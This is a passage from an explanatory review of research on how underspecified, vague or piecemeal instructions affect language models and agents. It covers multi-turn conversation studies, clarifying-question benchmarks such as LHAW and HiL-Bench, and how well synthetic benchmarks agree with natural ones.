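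In a second experiment, the instruction was always uninformative, but people and models saw up to 20 labelled sentences. Each sentence after the first had an even chance of showing which of two features determined the label, so a perfect reasoner would have a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of knowing the feature after six sentences. Every model fell short of this, as did the 96 people. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people, though Tamkin and colleagues caution that the participants may have been tired or distracted.

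The models also had trouble describing what they had learned. After 20 sentences, the researchers asked two of the best models to name the withheld category. The models could sometimes identify religious leaders or proper nouns but struggled with the other features, even when they had been labelling sentences accurately. Asking a model how it has interpreted a request is therefore not always a good way to find out, or at least it was not in 2022.

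In one of the paper's examples, which is closer to everyday use, the prompt contained two requests to create cloud storage for people with Japanese names, along with commands that placed the storage in Japan. The prompt didn't specify whether the location depended on the name. For new requests, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose a region other than Japan, and did so much more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name from the same group, again with storage in Japan, almost eliminated the problem. A user could easily miss such an error in a long command with many settings.

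### Vague and detailed versions of the same problem

A more direct way to study precision is to write each problem in several versions. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) did this with 30 problems, six in each of five categories. GPT-4 wrote a detailed version of each problem, then made it vaguer in two steps. The detailed prompts averaged 124 tokens and the vaguest 57. Without special prompting techniques, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vague versions to 83% on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%.

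The effect varied by category:

| Category | Vague (%) | Detailed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 45 | 92 | +47 |
| Logic puzzles | 50 | 86 | +36 |
| Code understanding | 48 | 77 | +29 |
| Everyday reasoning | 71 | 79 | +8 |
| Decision-making | 52 | 54 | +2 |

These differences are hard to interpret because of how GPT-4 made the vague versions. It was told to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". That might mean deleting guidance such as a hint to set up an equation, which leaves the problem solvable but gives the model more to work out, or deleting a constraint such as a number or condition, after which the original answer may no longer follow. Nobody checked the versions by hand, and the paper prints no sample problems, so readers can't tell how often either happened. The detailed versions may well have given away part of the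 method, since an instruction to remove guidance implies that they contained some.

Kim measures specificity by perplexity, which is how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. This measure is inconclusive because an unusual sentence can have high perplexity without adding any requirement, and a short, ordinary one such as "Use only whole numbers" can rule out most of the possible answers.

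The near-zero effect on decision-making is weak evidence because it comes from only six problems, with reference answers supplied by GPT-4. If a question has several defensible answers, a model can give a good one and still fail to match the reference, however detailed the prompt is. That would explain why accuracy stayed close to 50%. Kim suggests instead that detail can constrain a model's reasoning on open-ended questions, but a difference of two points on six problems can't show which explanation is right.

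Other reasons for caution are that a language model judged the answers and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The paper also describes o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, as a variant of the older GPT-3.5, so it isn't entirely clear which model produced the lower scores. Kim says the results should be read as indicating a direction rather than proving one.

*AmbigNLG* (Niwa and Iso, 2024), an earlier study, has a similar problem with leaked answers. The researchers added missing details, such as the text's length, style or theme, to writing instructions, and this raised GPT-3.5's word-overlap score by 15 points. For most kinds of detail, however, a language model had written the addition after seeing the reference answer, and the researchers kept an addition only if it brought GPT-4's output significantly closer to that answer. They tried to limit leakage, but an instruction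 to include certain words from the reference will naturally raise a score that counts matching words. The experiment shows that models can use such details, but it probably overstates how much an ordinary user would gain by adding them.

### Missing information or unused information

One can separate the two causes by finding out what restores the lost accuracy. If a model improves without learning anything new about what the user wants, it was failing to use information it already had. If only the user can supply what is needed, the information was missing from the prompt, and the 1/k limit applies however capable the model is.

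By this test, most of the loss from long lists of requirements comes from a failure to use information, except where requirements conflict. The prompts contained all the necessary information, and the models met the same requirements almost perfectly one at a time. When Yang and colleagues had a program rewrite the 19-requirement prompts using feedback from the checkers, Llama's accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The rewrites mainly reordered and merged the requirements, and sometimes dropped a few. The shortfall on AmbiBench after 20 labelled sentences is also a failure to use information.

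This also caused part of the loss on Kim's vague problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" gives the model no new information about a problem, but it raised GPT-4's accuracy on the vague versions from 60% to 72%. Taking the most common of five answers raised it to 75%. Accuracy on the detailed versions also rose, to 90% and 91% respectively. The remaining gaps of 18 and 16 points could reflect either missing facts or missing hints.

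The main problem with the minimal classification prompts, on the other hand, was that they did not specify the permitted labels. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that the loss from underspecified prompts "can hardly be reduced without user knowledge". When users followed task-specific guidelines on what to include, performance rose by an average of 15% to 82%, depending on the benchmark.

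The 22.6% loss on unstated requirements combines failures to meet requirements that could be inferred from the prompt with failures to meet ones that couldn't. Nobody could infer from "Explain the code snippet" that the developer wants at most 500 words. But a good travel agent whose client is planning a trip to China in July knows enough to bring up visas and the summer weather. The model has probably learned the relevant facts too, so omitting them would be a failure to apply them. Yang and colleagues did not ask people to carry out the same short prompts, so their results don't show how much of the loss a competent person would have avoided.

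## Conversations and agent tasks with missing information

A travel assistant that doesn't know a client's dates can ask for them, or the client can add them in the next message. Once the assistant has the dates, it no longer has to guess, so the 1/k limit no longer applies. This helps only if the model correctly uses details that arrive late and, when nobody volunteers them, notices that they are missing.

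### One instruction spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one instruction, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rates and the target in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever suited the conversation. The model being tested could attempt an answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the user had no pieces left to reveal.

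The researchers ran every instruction ten times with each of 15 models. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, with an average loss of 39% of its original score. The results for GPT-4.1 are fairly typical:

| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
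| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is a control where the model receives all the pieces at once as a list. Splitting an instruction also means rewriting it, which could lose information or make the task harder to understand. If the rewriting had caused the decline, scores would have fallen in the control too, but models kept 95.1% of their original score on average. Three of the smaller models lost between 8% and 14% of their score in the control, so the rewriting explains part of their decline.

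The control also shows that missing information alone doesn't explain the loss. By the last message, the model has all the information it would have had in the control, and it has usually had several chances to answer. If its last answer is still wrong, it has failed to use what it was told.

On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% with all the pieces in one message and 59.1% with one piece per message. When the user ended the conversation by repeating every piece, the score rose to 76.6%. That last message contained everything in the single-message version, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, using assumptions in place of missing details, and then build on these answers instead of starting again. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore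 do better to start a new one with all the requirements in one message.

Few real users reveal their requirements in so many small pieces, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also got lost when the researchers split instructions into only two pieces. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

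### Lower ability or less consistency

Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, so a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. They conclude that most of the drop in performance comes from inconsistency.

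That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, with scores of 0 or 100. If a model gets such a task right in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A fall from eight successes to two would change neither figure, although most people would call it a loss of ability. A safer conclusion is that models could usually still do the task on some attempts.

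Removing the randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received full instructions, but its unreliability stayed at around 30 when the instructions were spread over a conversation. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated user only supplied pieces of the instruction, whereas a real user might have objected to a bad answer.

### Agent tasks with details removed

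A wrong assumption can do more damage when the model is an agent, which carries out long tasks using software tools, because it may act on the assumption for dozens of steps. *LHAW* tests this by deleting details from agent tasks about the goal, the constraints (such as thresholds and rules), the inputs (such as which file to use) or the context (such as company jargon). In one example, the original task is to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still mentions both files and the spreadsheet to create, but leaves out the calculation.

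Gemini 3 Flash picked out the details and rated how much each one mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then ran agents on the altered variants of the tasks and sorted the variants by the results. Of the 285 variants in the final set, 121 are "outcome-critical", meaning that the agents in these trials always failed. Another 94 had mixed outcomes, and in the other 70 the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The average scores therefore understate the harm from losing an indispensable detail.

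The variants come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts, and how often it asked a question when it could:

| Benchmark and model | Full information | Details removed | Questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
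|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47.0 | 78.0 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46.0 | 72.0 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42.0 | 74.0 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44.0 | 65.0 | 50 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 |
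| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 32 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 91.0 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 0 |

Scoring agents on the best of three attempts favours guessing. An agent with a one-in-four chance of guessing a missing detail correctly has a 58% chance of getting it right at least once in three tries, but a user normally runs a task once.

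The MCP-Atlas results are the easiest to interpret because each variant has its own original task. Removing details cut success by about half, and letting models ask questions recovered 43% to 67% of the loss. On the 50 outcome-critical variants, asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%. In the other two benchmarks, several variants can share an original task. So although GPT-5.2 scored 91% on code repair when it could ask questions and 88% with full information, this doesn't mean that asking works better than having complete instructions. TheAgentCompany's tasks were also difficult to begin with. The researchers chose tasks on which models could complete at least half the steps on average, without requiring that they finish.

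On code repair, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. Without questions, however, Sonnet succeeded 45% of the time on the 31 outcome-critical variants, compared with 0% for GPT-5.2. Whether a detail is indispensable evidently depends on the model as well as the instruction, since some agents may find it in the code without being told.

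*LHAW* also compares missing details with vague ones. In a trial with 233 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% when the researchers deleted a detail and on 19.2% when they replaced it with vague wording, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase can lead an agent to make a confident assumption, while a deletion may make the gap easier to see.

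### What a question costs, and when it helps

Each question interrupts somebody, so an agent that asks about everything is a poor assistant. When the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the user as very busy, the agent asked 124 questions in 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When the prompt described the user as waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions and its progress rose by 25.6 points. On average, each of the additional 142 questions added less than half as much progress as each of the first 124.

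The value of an answer may also depend on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple model of this. Let V(t) be the improvement in success from receiving a missing detail at point t, and let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to then that depended on it. If the agent can't undo those actions, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

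A missing goal affects almost everything an agent does, so C(t) should rise quickly and an answer should soon lose its value. The agent can wait longer to ask for a missing file name, which affects only the steps that use the file.

To test this, the researchers took 84 of the *LHAW* variants and supplied the missing detail themselves at a fixed point, whether or not the agent would have asked. They measured each point as a share of the number of actions that the agent needed with full information. These are some of the success rates, again for the best of three attempts:

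| Missing detail | Full information | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

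On MCP-Atlas, agents recovered nearly all the lost performance when they got an answer about the goal early, but only a quarter of it when the answer came after 30% of the work. This fits the model, although the result covers just 18 combinations of task and agent.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none. The code-repair results contradict this, because even when the answer came 90% of the way through, success was 12 to 25 points higher than with no answer. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already changed, so the assumption that it can't undo its actions doesn't hold. On MCP-Atlas, the largest shortfall in the table is for late answers about inputs, with 25% success against 33% with no answer, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

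Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions unprompted, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. But in their experiment, answers about the goal didn't help on TheAgentCompany at any point, so bad timing is unlikely to have held the agents back there.

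### Noticing what is missing

An agent may not know at the start what it will need to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks with three to five gaps each, many of which the agent can discover only during the work. For example, one database question is about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, and the agent finds that nothing in the database defines "quick". Other gaps are ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

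The benchmark penalises both missing and needless questions. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. The main measure combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four gaps out of five with 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The results, in per cent, were:

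| Task and model | Success, full information | Success, questions allowed | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
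| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

These falls are so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed, so it can notice most of what is missing and still usually fail. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks.

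Ask-F1 is also a poor guide to success. On software engineering tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest success rate, because needless questions lower the score without harming the work. A sensible question can also count as needless, because the simulated human is a language model that answers only questions about the listed gaps and calls all others irrelevant.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, with 27.7% across both kinds of task. The margins of error were about five points, so it was not clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

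### When every sample agrees

Tools that compare several programs written from one description can ask the user a question whenever the programs disagree, so the model doesn't have to notice the missing information itself. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* shows that, on average, a model's programs do disagree more often when the description is underspecified. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two programs gave different outputs on a random test input was 2.79 times as high on underspecified descriptions as on the originals.

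The average does not show that on many tasks all the programs behave the same way. One problem, for example, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, while the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. On underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. They were both identical and wrong on 23% to 55% of tasks, compared with roughly 10% to 16% on the original descriptions.

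Disagreement reveals how unsure the model is, which is different from how many readings the text allows. If a model chooses reading i with probability qᵢ each time, the probability that n programs all follow the same reading is

q₁ⁿ + q₂ⁿ + … + qₖⁿ.

If a description has two readings and the model chooses each equally often, ten sampled programs will all agree only 0.2% of the time. If the model chooses one reading 99% of the time, all ten will agree 90% of the time, although the description is just as ambiguous. A user who meant the other reading then gets the wrong program without a clarifying question. It takes about 300 identical programs per task to be 95% confident that any other reading has a probability below 1%. The paper estimates that this would cost over $391 for 378 small problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

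The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate a tool that asks a question only when programs differ. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, its questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% on the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking a question. Even when it did ask, it could miss the main problem, because it asked only about differences between the programs. If all the programs are based on the same basic misunderstanding and differ only in how they handle an empty list, the tool asks about empty lists.

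Identical wrong programs do not always mean that the description is underspecified. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, such programs were about as common with the original descriptions as with the altered ones. The problems are hard, so a model can consistently make the same mistake even when the description is complete.

These results are compatible with the large differences that Laban and colleagues found between runs of the same conversation, because a model can make the same first assumption each time and still reach very different outcomes. Each of those runs had several messages, and the simulated user could change their order and wording, which gave the runs more opportunities to diverge.

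### Getting agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues tried to train better judgement in Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raised its expected reward whenever the question had more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. It also received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Recall, precision and task success all improved on new tasks, and training on either database queries or software engineering also helped with the other. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and the same simulated human answered the questions throughout.

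Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both include a tool for asking the user questions. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran these products on HiL-Bench tasks and found that the agents hardly used the tools, in some cases because the surrounding software discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code. With the default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on 3%.

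The researchers then added a separate question tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. Wording such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask" increased Codex's questions from 0.5 per attempt to 4.7 and raised its success rate to 53%. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from its default tendency not to ask. Similar wording raised Claude Code's success rate to only 12%. Claude Code did better with a rule against inferring answers from existing code, and its best result was 15%.

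Such strict instructions suit HiL-Bench, where every task has at least three gaps that the agent can't fill by itself. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the same agent would interrupt a user who had already said everything necessary. *LHAW* gives a small indication of the risk of asking unnecessary questions. On the 20 MCP-Atlas variants where agents could work out the missing detail, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 95% without questions and 85% with them, a difference of two tasks.

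## What synthetic benchmarks can and cannot show

LHAW and HiL-Bench both depend on language models, either to choose which details to remove or to play the user. Tests generated and marked entirely by a program, such as RegSet and RELIC, avoid that dependence. However, people rarely give models tasks like deciding whether aabab matches `(a*b)*`, so applying the scores to ordinary instructions requires several further assumptions.

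### What a program can guarantee

A program computes every answer in RegSet, so a perfect score is possible and every error is the model's. On Kim's decision-making problems, accuracy near 50% could reflect either weak models or debatable reference answers.

A program can also supply as many new items as anyone wants. Petty and colleagues prove that with n nonterminals and t terminals there are at least

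2^(n³ + nt − 2n)

different grammars in RELIC's format. For ten of each, that is 2¹⁰⁸⁰, a number with 326 digits. If researchers suspect that a model has trained on RELIC's 200 published grammars, they can generate others of the same sizes and see whether its score falls. The new grammars would still pose the same kind of problem, though. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that success shows only that a model can apply a known method to a new case, not that it could have devised the method.

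Experimenters can also vary one property at a time, as long as the properties are logically independent. In RELIC, they are not entirely independent. A grammar with many terminals must also have many lexical rules, because every terminal needs a lexical rule to produce it. Even in the 200 selected grammars, these two counts had a correlation of 0.54.

Even when a benchmark's answers are known for certain, a model may be able to find them without following the instruction. Some RELIC grammars can't produce ten strings of every length, so a string's length gives a slight clue to whether it matches the grammar. Matching and non-matching strings may also contain symbols in different proportions. RELIC's prompts therefore include no labelled examples, because a model could learn this difference from them without using the grammar. If designers overlook a shortcut like this, they will generate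 thousands of items that all contain it.

### From a synthetic score to a general claim

RegSet's scores support the claim that imprecise instructions are harder for language models only if the difficulty carries over from formulas to English, from ByT5 to other models, from judging strings to producing outputs, and from definite instructions to ones that leave the user's intention unclear.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that any regular expression has an equivalent English description, though it may be cumbersome. The choice of description affects how much interpretation is left to the model. A literal translation of `b|(b(a|b))*` is "either b, or any number of two-letter blocks, each consisting of b followed by a or b". A more helpful one is "either b, or any string of even length with b in every odd position". Results on formulas won't carry over to English if a model's errors come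 from misreading symbols, or if pretraining has given it much more practice with English than with formulas. One could test this by giving the same model both versions and checking whether the same expressions cause errors. GPT-3 did no better than guessing in either form, so its results can't show whether they do.

A benchmark score covers only the model tested, while a proof about a class of transformers covers every model in the class. ByT5 had trained on one kind of task with a thousand expressions, whereas current assistants have trained on a great variety of tasks and can often reason in text before they answer. If narrow training caused ByT5's errors on RegSet, current assistants may not make them, and the string-rewriting experiments suggest that it caused at least some. RELIC gives some reason to expect similar difficulties across models, because most of the eight models it tested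 had difficulty with the same grammars. The exceptions were gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini, which resembled each other more than the rest, probably because both tended to answer Yes.

When an instruction is broader, it can be harder to judge whether an output satisfies it but easier to produce one that does, so results on recognition don't support claims about writing or planning. Some synthetic tests do ask for an output. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Finlayson and colleagues note that each command can be treated as an instruction, but each allows only one correct output, so SCAN can't show how breadth affects production. A better test would give a model a regular expression and accept any matching string it writes. Comparing its errors on this task with its errors in judging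 strings would show whether breadth affects the two tasks differently.

**Definite instructions and guessed intentions.** Synthetic benchmarks are weakest at showing how well a model guesses what someone intends, because a regular expression has no author whose wishes the model could misjudge. An experimenter can imitate an unstated wish by hiding a requirement, as Tamkin and colleagues did when they didn't tell the model which feature decided the answer, but the experimenter then also sets how likely each intention is. Real users' intentions are often more predictable, so a model that understands people well may do better in practice than on the synthetic test.

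A narrower claim may need fewer assumptions. For example, to conclude that current models will make errors when they check strings against regular expressions, we need only assume that they have the same difficulties as ByT5. A claim that needs all four assumptions is less certain. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true.

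### Whether synthetic and natural tests rank models alike

One way to check whether a synthetic result carries over is to see whether synthetic and natural tests put the same systems in the same order. A common measure of this is Kendall's τ. If two tests agree on the order of C pairs of systems and disagree on D pairs, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

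Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?*, compared 20 approaches to question answering from 2016 to 2020. Ten were older networks, and ten used pretrained transformers such as BERT. The researchers ranked them on SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about passages of text, and compared this ranking with those from 32 other benchmarks. Four of these illustrate the range:

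- **NewsQA** has questions that people wrote about news articles.
- **The Children's Book Test** takes passages from real stories and removes a word, which the system has to supply. In the version below, the missing words are common nouns.
- **WikidataSyntheticQA** strings together facts from the database Wikidata, such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", and blanks out part of one. The question may use different names from the passage, for instance "The River City" for Decatur.
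- **FuzzySyntheticQA** has passages of 150 random words. Each question repeats the words around the answer after a program has replaced some with related words, moved some and deleted others.

From the published scores, one can count how many pairs of approaches each benchmark puts in the same order as SQuAD:

| Benchmark | Two older approaches (45 pairs) | Two pretrained approaches (45 pairs) | All approaches (190 pairs) |
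|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 38 | 40 | 178 |
| Children's Book Test | 37 | 39 | 176 |
| WikidataSyntheticQA | 40 | 41 | 177 |
| FuzzySyntheticQA | 40 | 17 | 69 |

WikidataSyntheticQA doesn't read like English, but it agrees with SQuAD about as well as NewsQA does (τ is about 0.86 and 0.87 respectively). FuzzySyntheticQA agrees with SQuAD just as well on the older approaches but fails to agree on the pretrained ones, so a synthetic result that holds for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

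The failure may be partly due to training. The largest SpanBERT model scored 88.7% on SQuAD but 0.4% on FuzzySyntheticQA, where picking one of the 150 words at random would score about 0.7%. Three other pretrained models also scored near chance, so they had learned essentially nothing, even though Liu and colleagues tried six training settings for each approach.

The researchers conclude that synthetic benchmarks agree with natural ones only when they test skills that the natural ones also require. WikidataSyntheticQA shows how a generator can help identify such a skill. When they removed alternative names from it, every approach scored almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty came from recognising different names for the same thing.

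Scores on bAbI, an older synthetic benchmark, agreed poorly with scores on SQuAD, partly because bAbI was too easy to reveal differences between the approaches. On its first task, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%. The other two were both versions of SpanBERT, one of which came second on SQuAD.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested each approach on the same kind of question, so their results don't concern generalisation to unfamiliar tasks. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) came closer in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, which compares tests of compositional generalisation. They used two synthetic datasets, SCAN and COGS, and two human-written ones, GeoQuery and Spider. In COGS the model translates sentences into logical formulas, and in GeoQuery and Spider it translates questions into database queries. They divided the four datasets into training and test sets in 18 ways in total,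 some at random and others by keeping longer items or certain combinations for the test.

Each of the 18 tests produced a ranking of six approaches. The average rank correlation (τ) between two tests was 0.22, compared with 0.76 between repeated runs of the same test. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests passed 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. Tests based on human-written data agreed with each other best, at 0.54, compared with 0.22 between synthetic tests and 0.19 between synthetic and human-written ones.

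Synthetic benchmarks can give conflicting results about the same model. On the COGS test of new combinations, the pretrained transformers BART and T5 scored 78.6% and 82.9%. On the SCAN test that puts the word "jump" in new combinations, BART scored 0.4% and T5 scored 95.0%. Someone who used only one of these tests would conclude either that the two models are about equally good at recombining words or that BART can't do it at all.

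Synthetic data in general is too simple an explanation for these results. Eight of the ten synthetic tests come from SCAN, so 28 of the 45 comparisons between synthetic tests compare one SCAN test with another. COGS is also synthetic, but of the four datasets it had the highest average agreement with the others (0.36). SCAN also has a different task from the other three datasets, with actions as the required output instead of logical formulas or queries.

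High agreement can also be misleading. In half of the ten closest pairs, one of the tests used a random split of the data, so the shared ranking may reflect general ability more than skill with new combinations. Two of the ten pairs match a Spider test with the same SCAN test, on which five of the six approaches scored between 0% and 1.1%, so their agreement depends largely on tiny differences. With only six approaches to rank, chance can also change any single value of τ considerably.

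These older studies raise the question of which RegSet demands also occur in ordinary instructions. Many long procedures require the reader to keep track of what has happened so far, as strings with many execution states do. Modular counting is rarer, though "take one tablet on alternate days" requires it. If RegSet's results on execution states also hold for newer models, they may therefore matter more in practice than its results on periodic languages.

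### RELIC and general benchmarks

Petty and colleagues compared RELIC with four benchmarks of more general ability: IFEval, IFEvalCode (instruction following in programming), MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). As each model's RELIC score, they used the length of the longest strings that it could classify reliably above its minimum accuracy. They report that this length "broadly correlates" with the other scores, but give no correlation coefficients.

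Only eight models were tested on RELIC, which is too few to establish much. A correlation of 0.7 across eight models would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. Even this wide interval assumes that the models are independent, but five come from OpenAI and two are versions of Gemma 3.

The pattern also isn't specific to instruction following, since generally stronger models tend to do better on science questions, word limits and grammars alike. To show that RELIC measures something particular to following instructions, researchers would need to test whether it still predicts IFEval scores across many models with similar MMLU-Pro scores. Petty and colleagues use the comparison mainly to argue that low RELIC scores don't just reflect confusion about the format, and it modestly supports that claim.

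Even when models rank similarly on two tests, training for one may not help with the other. Goldstein and colleagues found, for example, that training on LIFT prompts barely helped on other benchmarks.

### Altering realistic tasks by program

Many researchers now build partly synthetic benchmarks by starting with a realistic task and using a program or a language model to change one thing about it. LHAW removes details from agent tasks, Laban and colleagues spread an instruction over several messages, and Yang and colleagues vary which ten requirements a prompt states. The Children's Book Test, an early example, removes words from real stories.

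This makes the step from formulas to English unnecessary. The original task also serves as a control, so if a model succeeds on it and fails on the altered version, the difficulty of the original can't explain the failure. However, the experimenter can no longer be certain that only the intended property has changed.

Extending an earlier experiment on COGS, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words in GeoQuery and SCAN with meaningless strings of similar length to test whether pretrained models had benefited from seeing those words before. The pretrained models' accuracy fell sharply, but the accuracy of models trained from scratch did not. This is probably because the pretrained models were familiar with the original words, but a tokeniser may also split a meaningless string into more pieces than a common word, which could make it harder to copy. The replacement also changed how the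 six approaches ranked. The rank correlation (τ) between the original and altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and 0.23 to 0.29 for SCAN.

Additional controls can reduce some of the uncertainty. Laban and colleagues used a single-message control to separate the effect of rewriting an instruction from the effect of spreading it over several messages. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. The reference answer may not be the only good one, and the best possible score is often unknown. If the original task is public, a model may also have seen it in training and fill in a deleted detail from memory.

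### Which tests can support which claims

The choice of test depends on the claim:

| Claim | Fully synthetic test | Realistic task altered by program | Sample of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure exists | Yes, for the formal task | Yes, if the altered task still has a clear answer | Yes, if someone can judge the answers reliably |
| A certain property causes it | Yes, if other properties stay constant | Often, with suitable controls | Rarely, because many properties vary together |
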